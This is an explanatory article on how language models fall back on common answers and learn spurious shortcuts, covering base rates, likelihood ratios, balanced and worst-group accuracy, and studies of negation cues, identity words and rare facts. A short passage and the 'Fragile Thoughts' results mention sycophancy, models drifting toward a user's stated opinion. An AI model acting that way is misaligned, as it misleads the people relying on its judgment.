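# Majority-based shortcuts in language models and their errors on minority cases

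## When the most common answer is right and when it is a mistake

Language models learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text, so they tend to repeat answers that often followed similar questions in that text. This is usually sensible. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so "right-handed" is the best guess about a stranger. But if the stranger has ink smudged along the edge of the left hand, "left-handed" becomes the better guess. A model that still answers "right-handed" shows a *majority default*, which means that it gives the most common answer in its training data even though the details of the case favour another answer strongly enough to outweigh that frequency.

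The last condition matters a good deal because unusual details are often weak evidence. A model that dropped the common answer at every odd detail would be wrong more often than if it had kept that answer. Working out when a detail is strong enough evidence to change the answer takes a little probability theory.

### How evidence outweighs a base rate

Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a certain disease. That 1% is the *base rate*, or prior: how common an answer is before anyone knows anything about the particular case. A symptom or a test result is *case-specific evidence*, a detail that makes the disease more or less likely than its base rate. The strength of such a detail is its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more often it turns up in people who have the disease than in people who do not. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of disease once the evidence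 is in. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the form that Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, use for clinicians:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 1% base rate means odds of 1 to 99. A finding that is 20 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it raises the odds to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Suppose 80 of them show the finding, as do 4% of the 9,900 healthy patients, or 396 people. Then 80 of the 476 patients with the finding have the disease.

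| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Posterior | Best single guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none available | 1% | no disease |
| 1% | 20 | about 17% | no disease |
| 1% | 500 | about 83% | disease |
| 20% | 20 | about 83% | disease |

If a finding raises the probability of a disease from a base rate of 1% to 17%, "no disease" is still the best single guess. It will be right about five times in six, and giving it doesn't mean the doctor ignored the finding. If the finding raises the probability to 83%, the same answer is a majority default. With a 1% base rate, disease becomes the more likely answer only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99, so we can't tell whether "no disease" was a mistake without knowing how strong the evidence was.

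The last row of the table shows a different source of error. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the disease, a patient with the finding has an 83% chance of being ill, compared with 17% in the general population. A model that learned its frequencies from the general population will give the common answer too often in the clinic, even if it weighs the finding perfectly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another. The formula assumes that the two populations differ only in the proportion of ill patients, so that ill patients look the same in both, and so do healthy ones.

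### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The best guess about what is true is often a poor guide to what to do. Let *p* be the probability of disease. A doctor who does nothing runs an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. A doctor who acts runs an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

*p* > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

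If missing the disease does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a patient should get a further test when the chance of disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. A patient with a 17% chance should therefore be tested, even though they probably don't have the disease, while a patient with no suspicious finding, whose chance is 1%, should not.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine decades ago. Doctors have made little use of it, which Nixon and colleagues attribute to the need to put a number on every harm in advance. They instead start with the probability *p* and calculate (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting. At 17%, that is about five. In one of their examples, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is roughly 6%. Antibiotics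 make sense for her only if under-treating is some 16 times worse than over-treating. Nixon and colleagues judge that it is not, and recommend waiting.

The threshold for acting can fall almost anywhere. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. Elkan notes that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He also points out that standard learning algorithms, which aim to maximize accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 50%. That amounts to treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. So a model can estimate the probability of disease correctly and still give the common answer, "nothing to worry about", to someone who should be tested.

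### Why average accuracy barely registers the error

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that a model gets right. If 50 of 1,000 cases have a rare correct answer and the rest share a common one, a model that always gives the common answer scores 95% overall but 0% on the rare class. Its *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies on each class, is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as coin-tossing would achieve. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) uses the same proportions to explain balanced accuracy. Real learning methods sometimes produce a rule this crude. Elkan describes a standard decision-tree program that often prunes the whole tree to a single answer when all classes but one are rare.

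A model that finds 40 of the 50 rare cases but wrongly flags 60 of the 950 common ones has a balanced accuracy of about 87%. Its plain accuracy is 93%, two points lower than that of the model that always gives the common answer. Choosing between the two by plain accuracy would therefore favor the model that finds no rare cases.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic judges, which check the output of language models for rule violations, on 1,000 examples, of which 83 were violations. One judge caught 63 of the violations and had an accuracy of 85%. The other caught only 47 but had an accuracy of 90%, because it raised fewer false alarms. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. Whether it is the better judge depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but balanced accuracy weights the errors only by how common each class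 is. With 50 rare cases and 950 common ones, one missed rare case lowers it as much as 19 false alarms. That may be far too little weight for a dangerous disease and too much for a trivial one.

Averaging accuracy over classes can still hide an error. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers of hair colour. Women who are not blond make up 44% of it, blond women 14%, men who are not blond 41% and blond men 1%. A classifier that was perfect on women but labelled every man "not blond" would have an accuracy of 99% and a balanced accuracy of about 97%, since it would still recognise 14 in every 15 blond people. But it would be wrong about every blond man, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the groups, would be 0%. Of the three measures, only worst-group accuracy reveals the problem, and it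 requires somebody to define the groups beforehand.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Researchers define those groups in different ways, so the meaning of "minority" varies. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts papers by how they define a group.

Some work goes by the label alone. The minority is then a rare answer, like the disease with a 1% base rate.

Other work defines minorities by the combination of a label and another attribute. Blond men are a minority in this sense in CelebA, although neither men (42% of the pictures) nor blond people (15%) are especially scarce. Errors on these groups come from a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not make the label true. For example, being male is correlated with not being blond in CelebA, but it does not determine a person's hair colour.

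In the everyday sense, a *minority group* is a group of people who are few in the population or in the data. The correct answer for a member of such a group may still be common. If a member of a small ethnic group has influenza, for example, a model that defaults to common diagnoses will diagnose it correctly. The term *minority case* covers only a case whose correct answer, or whose combination of features and answer, is rare in the data. Minority groups and minority cases overlap when a disease looks different in a small group, or when the frequencies a model learned from everyone else do not hold for that group.

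Yang and colleagues show how these situations differ by splitting Bayes' rule into factors. They divide the input into core features, which bear on the label wherever the model works, and attributes such as the background of a picture:

P(label | input) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(attribute | label, core) / P(attribute | core)] × P(label)

When one label is rare in the training data, the last factor, the base rate, is lower. A spurious correlation distorts the middle factor because the attribute is more strongly associated with the label in training than it will be in use. When one kind of person is rare in the training data, this also affects the middle factor and makes the model less confident about people of that kind. Only the first factor can safely be reused in a new setting.

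In two standard text datasets, MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, to be classified by whether one follows from the other) and CivilComments (online comments, some of them toxic), the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training data. If the test data have the same proportions, a model can get every example in that group wrong and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

### The opposite error: ignoring the base rate

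The best-known mistake in psychology is the opposite one, giving too little weight to how common each answer is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The prior odds in the two groups differed by a factor of (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44. By Bayes' rule, the odds implied by their estimates should differ by the same factor, however informative the sketch. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, a factor of about 1.2 in odds.

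The participants did understand base rates, since they correctly answered 30% and 70% when asked about a man they knew nothing about. But the median answer in both groups moved to 50% when they read a sketch that Kahneman and Tversky had written to give no clue to the man's profession. They had let worthless evidence override the base rate, an error called *base-rate neglect*. A doctor who diagnoses the rare disease at a posterior probability of 17% makes the same error, while one who rules it out because the patient has an 83% chance of not having it makes the error of the majority default.

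People also revise away from the prior, but not far enough, a pattern that the psychologist Ward Edwards called conservatism in 1968. Shavit (2026), who discusses his work in *Two base rates, two weights*, adds that the pattern alone does not show whether people give the prior too much weight or the evidence too little. The same ambiguity applies to language models. A model may answer with the common diagnosis because its prior is too strong or because the decisive detail hardly affected its output, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

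Early tests found base-rate neglect in language models. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. This weakness faded quickly in newer models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several generations of models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from a stated prior and a series of noisy measurements. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the correct posterior, but those that could reason at length first computed it almost exactly in the simpler version of the task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also run code, it came close even where no exact formula exists.

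So a capable model with time to reason can do the arithmetic. But Filbry and colleagues gave their models the prior and the exact probability of every measurement, and a patient's question includes neither. The model has to estimate the base rate and judge which details matter and how much. That judgment is easy when a detail is decisive. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) described a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told that the woman had recently performed surgery, both models became nearly certain that she was the doctor. They had estimated that practically no nurses perform surgery, and evidence that strong outweighs almost any base rate.

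When the evidence is messier, a bad prior makes models' estimates substantially worse. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports an experiment that held a patient's data fixed and varied only an earlier risk estimate in the prompt, which was either 10% or 90%. The models' error was 0.245 larger, on a scale from 0 to 1, when that estimate pointed away from the patient's later outcome than when it pointed toward it. The clinical data given to the models were therefore not enough to cancel a wrong starting point. This does not prove that the models relied too heavily on the prior, because Bayes' rule itself requires an estimate to move with its prior.

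### Conformity is something else

The word "majority" can also cause confusion with conformity, which means adopting an answer because other people have given it. A language model can do something similar when the prompt reports how others voted. It can also drift towards the user's stated opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy, which *BASIL* (2025) assesses against Bayesian updating. A majority default instead comes from frequencies in the training data, so it remains even when the prompt contains no votes or opinions.

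Other people's answers can be good evidence. If colleagues are usually right and reached their views independently, they are much more likely to agree on an answer when it is right than when it is wrong, so a model should move towards their view. Conformity is an error only when the model moves further than this evidence justifies.

### Shortcuts

Besides falling back on the overall base rate, a model can also miss minority cases by relying on a cue that usually goes with the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, named this *shortcut learning*. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on most training examples but fails where the correlation behind it does not hold. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners.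 The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places. Tests on similar pictures could not have revealed this, because rules based on position, shape or the number of white pixels all give the same answers there. They also cite a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the picture. It then predicted from the hospital's base rate of pneumonia instead of from the patient's lungs. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, which does nothing to prevent this. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that a model can reach high accuracy on spurious cues alone if they go with the label closely enough in the data.

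## How skewed labelled data teaches a classifier the shortcut

A language model can learn a shortcut from labelled text, just as the network that sorted stars from moons learned one from labelled pictures. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a great deal of general text and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of one task with the right answers attached. Those examples also carry accidental features of how people collected them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a process that can make a model start relying on such features.

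Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of examples, x_i is a text, y_i its correct label, f_θ(x_i) the model's output and ℓ the loss on that example. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. It is 0 when the model is certain and right, 0.69 when it gives the correct label 50%, and 3.0 when it gives it 5%. Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces it fastest. Every example counts equally in the average, so training usually makes a change that helps many examples and hurts a few.

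### Negation words in MultiNLI

In each MultiNLI pair, the second sentence (the hypothesis) may follow from the first (the premise), conflict with it or do neither. The labels for these are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and when they needed a contradiction they often reached for a negation word. The counts in *Mind the GAP* cover a training set of 206,175 pairs, where "negation" means that the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing":

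| Correct label | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

Contradiction is the right label for a third of all pairs, but for 76% of the pairs with a negation word.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model could detect only whether a negation word is present. At first it gives each label a probability of one third, so its loss is 1.10 on every pair. Let *p* be the probability it gives to "contradiction" for pairs with a negation word. Under the usual loss, each contradiction among these pairs raises the model's score for that label by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each of the other pairs lowers it by an amount proportional to *p*. At the start, the increases add up to about 7,400 and the decreases to about 1,200. They balance when *p* reaches 76%. By then the average loss on these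 pairs has fallen from 1.10 to 0.71, although it has risen to 2.27 on the entailments among them and to 2.00 on the neutral pairs.

A real model sees both sentences and could learn to compare them. But comparing them requires combining many features, while the cue is a single word, so learning the cue reduces the loss sooner. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, call the examples that fit such a pattern *majority examples* of their label and the rest *minority examples*. A pair whose hypothesis contains "never" is a majority example if its label is contradiction and a minority example if its label is entailment.

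Negation is only one of the cues in data of this kind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports an experiment on SNLI, a similar dataset, in which a small model saw only the hypotheses and chose the right label 61.6% of the time. Always giving one answer would score 33.3%, and the same model scored 89.4% when it saw both sentences. A hypothesis alone can't show whether it contradicts its premise, so most of the 28-point gain over the constant answer must come from the way people wrote the hypotheses.

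A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o edit a cue out of a text while keeping the meaning, then measuring whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They tried ten cues from MultiNLI on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of its associated label were ten times higher in the data when the pattern was present.

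### Identity words in CivilComments

The CivilComments dataset labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for models that face new conditions, also records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. One of its harmless examples is "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Classifiers trained on such data can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. This shortcut is right often enough to lower the average loss, but it fails on comments like this one.

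Under ordinary training, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT classifier was right on 92.6% of the test comments, but on only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups (each identity combined with each label). Korakakis and colleagues obtained 85.2% on average and 63.5% on minority examples. The gap is large in both studies, though its size varies considerably with the set-up. These groups include both toxic and harmless comments, so a low score can come from missed abuse as well as false alarms.

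Ravuru and Srivastava's program found ten cues in CivilComments, six of which contained identity words. Removing the cues lowered the probability that both BERT and RoBERTa assigned to the associated label. The program often removed several cues at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on any single word's contribution.

### How far a cue shifts the answer

How much should a cue like this move the answer? Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive it for an idealised model whose probabilities match its training data exactly. Let Y be the label (1 or 0), *c* the relevant content of the text and *s* the value of the shortcut feature. Bayes' rule gives the odds of label 1:

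P(Y=1 | c, s) / P(Y=0 | c, s) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(c, s | Y=1) / P(c, s | Y=0)]

Now assume that content and shortcut are independent once the label is known. Then P(c, s | Y) equals P(c | Y) × P(s | Y), and the last factor splits in two. The part with *c* combines with the base rate to give the odds from the content alone. Taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log-odds(Y=1 | c, s) = log-odds(Y=1 | c) + λ(s)

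λ(s) = log [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

So λ(s) is the logarithm of the cue's likelihood ratio in the training data, and the model adds it to the score of every case that has the cue, whatever else the text contains.

One of their tasks is to tell from a short biography whether someone is a paralegal (label 1) or an attorney (label 0). Suppose that men make up 5% of the paralegals in the training data and 95% of the attorneys. Then λ(man) = log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94. If a biography's content is worth +2 in log-odds, the content alone makes "paralegal" 88% likely. If the biography is about a man, adding λ(man) lowers the log-odds to −0.94, and the model gives "paralegal" a probability of only 28%. If it is about a woman, λ is +2.94 and the same content yields 99%. The model classifies a male paralegal correctly only if the content alone makes "paralegal" more than 95% likely.

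A weaker correlation shifts the prediction much less. With 25% and 75% in place of 5% and 95%, λ(man) is −1.10, and the classifier still gives the man's biography a 71% probability of "paralegal". Before Matton and colleagues adjusted it, the training data for this task had 173 men among 1,146 paralegals and 13,064 men among 21,169 attorneys. Those counts give a λ(man) of about −1.41, which would make the probability 64%.

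The 28% estimate is correct for a population like the training data. It is wrong only when the model is applied to people among whom gender and occupation are related differently. The general-population estimate in the last section failed in the specialist clinic for a similar reason, except that the outdated quantity was the base rate of the disease rather than the likelihood ratio of the cue.

The independence assumption fails if male and female paralegals tend to describe different duties. The content then already carries part of the evidence that gender provides, so adding the full λ counts that part twice.

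### Six models with the correlation reversed

Matton and colleagues then fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on deliberately skewed data. For the biographies, they used the 95% and 5% rates from the example above. In a second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a final sentence giving the user's opinion. "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The experimenters added these sentences at random within each label, so independence holds by design. It is less certain for the biographies, because many were genuine texts about men or women and the rest were versions that a language model had edited to change the gender.

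They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of label 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of label 0. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the ranking is almost entirely upside down. The underlying problems and biographies stayed the same in every test, and only the pairing of cue and label changed. These are the averages over the six models, with training on all the words of each example as well as on the answer:

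| Task and fine-tuning | Same correlation as in the skewed data | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, skewed data | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Maths, balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Occupation, skewed data | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, balanced data | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

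The skewed models scored 0.96 and 0.99 on data like their training data, so a developer who tested them only on such data would think they worked well. When the correlation was reversed, the maths graders ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 6 times in 100, and their accuracy was 5.9%. Training on the answer alone made little difference in maths (0.077) and some difference in the occupation task (0.378).

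The maths result is more dramatic, but it is weaker evidence about labelled data. The models already followed the user's opinion before any fine-tuning, with a score of 0.113, so the skewed labels mostly preserved an existing tendency. For occupation, the untuned models made little use of gender, and fine-tuning on skewed data lowered the reversed score from 0.762 to 0.271. Even on test data in which gender carried no information, the skewed models scored slightly lower than the untuned ones. When fine-tuned on balanced data, the same models scored about 0.94 or more on all three tests, which shows that they could have learned to use the content.

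The formula also fits the difference between the two tasks. Models scored only about 0.7 in maths after balanced training, so the content gave them weak evidence, which a fixed λ overturns more often. When Matton and colleagues trained models with the correlation at 75% strength and then reversed it, the models still scored 0.878 on the occupation task but only 0.380 in maths.

### Why fitting the minority examples does not help

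Once a model has learned the cue, the minority training examples have a large loss, so further training concentrates on them, and a big network usually ends up classifying them correctly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained BERT on MultiNLI until it was right on at least 99.9% of the training pairs in every group. On new pairs, it was right 82.5% of the time overall but only 65.7% in the worst group. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral pairs with negation words, although entailments with negation are rarer.

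The network had memorised many of its minority examples. It got them right through details peculiar to each one, such as an unusual combination of words, which don't help with a new pair. An *overparameterised* model is so large that it can fit every training example whichever rule it follows, by memorising the exceptions. To explain why a network would memorise the minority examples, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) hypothesise in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favours the solution with the fewest exceptions to memorise.

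Their simulation has 3,000 examples and a very clear spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of them. A model that relies on this feature has to memorise the other 300. The core feature points to the true label in every group, but it is noisy, and even its best use misclassifies about 16% of examples, or some 480. The model therefore has less to memorise if it relies on the spurious feature. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, that strategy would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in this version the largest models had the lowest error on the worst group. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified linear setting, a sufficiently overparameterised model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong when the minority is small enough and the spurious feature clear enough.

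These experiments became known for the finding that larger models can do worse on minority groups. Widening an image classifier of hair colour raised its error on the worst group from 25.6% to more than 60%, while its average error fell. But the training gave minority groups extra weight, which is one of several rebalancing methods. The extra weight helped small models but not large ones. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size.

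The problem can also occur in a model with fewer parameters than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input predicted the label perfectly. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The ideal predictor would use only the perfect input, and under Matton and colleagues' formula no finite λ could outweigh content that determines the label. The trained model still relied on the larger input. It classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of test examples when the correlation was reversed.

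After the model has classified every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. For a linear model, this leads towards the smallest weights that still separate all the examples by a fixed margin. This favours large inputs, since an input ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. The model can then fit the hundred or so exceptions through their noise, because weights built from one example's noise change that example's score a lot and the others' very little. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut even when the content fully determines the label.

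### Larger models and models that reason

BERT is old and small, and even the largest of Matton and colleagues' models is far less capable than frontier models. More capable models are less easily misled by some cues. Korakakis and colleagues trained models of several sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which heavy word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 70.8% between the medium and large versions of GPT-2, but only from 77.8% to 78.9% between T5-large and the roughly four times larger T5-3B. On PAWS, where paired sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning, T5-3B scored only 51.2%.

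Better pretraining can help with one cue but not another. RoBERTa is about the same size as BERT but was trained on much more text. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, it scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with about 52% for BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. Better handling of grammar makes word overlap less useful as a shortcut, but it doesn't help a model separate mentions of identity from toxicity if the two go together in the labels.

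The evidence on newer models mostly concerns cues in the prompt. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested how well models withstand faults inserted into a chain of reasoning. Each tenfold increase in model size raised robustness to a wrong calculation by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but robustness to sycophantic cues by only 0.03, from an already high 0.92. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. GPT-4o and Llama 4 also did worse when the usual pairing of structure and subject changed, but without access to their training data, nobody can be sure that reliance on these links was the cause.

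Letting models reason at length has had mixed results so far, though it might be expected to help models like Matton and colleagues', which had to answer with a single letter and could not check a solution. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on predicting grades from data that included spurious features. With longer reasoning, predictions got worse for every Claude model tested and much worse for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, but improved for Qwen3-32B. A few worked examples in the prompt removed the problem, which suggests that the models could use information about which features mattered but had lacked it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

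Training on written-out reasoning can still leave a shortcut in place. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small models that learned to compute (a − b) × c in steps, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. The models skipped the intermediate step more often for values of c that make 0 a likely answer. Changing the training method does not reliably prevent shortcuts either. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on correct answers with two methods that learn from judgments of better and worse answers. Those two methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while fine-tuning on correct answers did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

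## How the frequency of facts in training text affects answers

Before anyone fine-tunes a language model on labelled examples, its developers *pretrain* it to predict the next word throughout an enormous collection of text. This text needs no labels, because the right answer at each point is the word the writer used. The loss is the same as for the classifiers in the last section, so the model again does best by matching the frequencies in its training data. If 95 of every 100 passages continue a sentence one way, the model should give that continuation a probability of 95%.

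The base rates a model learns in pretraining reflect how often people write about things, which can differ greatly from how often those things happen.

### Likely words on tasks with one right answer

When a task has exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, it seems that the probability of the answer as a piece of English shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that it would matter anyway. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

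P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The probability of an output given an input depends on two factors, how well the output fits the input and the output's base rate as a string of words. Only one output fits a cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for all others and the base rate should make no difference. But neural networks hardly ever give a probability of exactly zero. A model that is slightly unsure of the decoding has several candidates left, and the base rate helps it choose among them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

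The cipher rot-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that asked whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl", and it wrote "own". Suppose GPT-4 treated "bjy" as 50 times as likely to appear if the word was "owl" as if it was "own", but "own" was 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence. The odds for "own" are then 1,000/50, or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. A model can therefore have learned the cipher fairly well and still give the wrong word, because a likelihood ratio of 50 can't outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

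To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They used another language model to replace some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled most of the words to make the outputs more improbable still. For the last task in the table below, they compared common words with rare ones instead. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
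|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Few people will need a model to produce a scrambled sentence, but the owl sentence comes from a more realistic test. The researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely but grammatical one. Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 wrote the likelier, wrong word more often than the right one. In another of these sentences, about a need to collaborate with otters, GPT-4 replaced "otters" with "others".

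If the Bayesian account is right, the base rate should also affect answers more when the model has learned less about the task. GPT-4 had learned the rarer cipher rot-10 much less well than rot-13. Its rot-10 answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and many were famous sayings. For example, it decoded a sentence about a professor who had won awards in journalism as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

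How often a task appears in training text also matters. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and descending order with 80%, and mentions of those two orders are about equally common.

Those models had to answer at once. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when it used second letters. The gap returned on harder material, such as lists in which every word began with "i". The effect of output probability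 was more persistent. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, and it reasoned at greater length on the improbable ones. A current model that can run code doesn't need to guess at a cipher, so these scores are out of date, but the mechanism still matters for questions that no short program can settle.

"Likely" here means likely in context, which is different from common in general. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. The models agreed closely, with "Sahara" making up 99% of the answers in its category. But of the words the models gave in each category, their favourite was also the most common in general use in only 14 of the 96. How often a word occurs is therefore a poor guide to what a model will answer.

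### Facts that appear in few documents

Frequency has a more basic effect on facts than on skills such as decoding ciphers, because a model may never learn a fact that it has seen only a few times. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this by searching the training text of several open models. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

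The count of relevant documents is crude, since only a third of the sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. Two checks suggest that models' lower accuracy on questions with few documents isn't just because questions about obscure things are harder. People who could see the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

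Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters (in their introduction) or more than a quintillion (in their results) to do well on rare facts. The estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey later work in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and find that failures on rare knowledge persist, although larger models do better on average.

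If a model has never learned a rare fact, it gives the common answer because it lacks that fact, not because it weighs the evidence badly. Supplying the fact corrects the problem. When Kandpal and colleagues put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, the models no longer did worse on rare facts.

### When a common fact suppresses a rarer one

Models can also answer wrongly when the training text contained the right answer. Brazil's capital was Rio de Janeiro until 1960 and has been Brasília since then. Most text about Brazil's capital concerns Brasília, so a model asked for the capital in 1950 may answer "Brasília", as if the question specified only the country and not the year.

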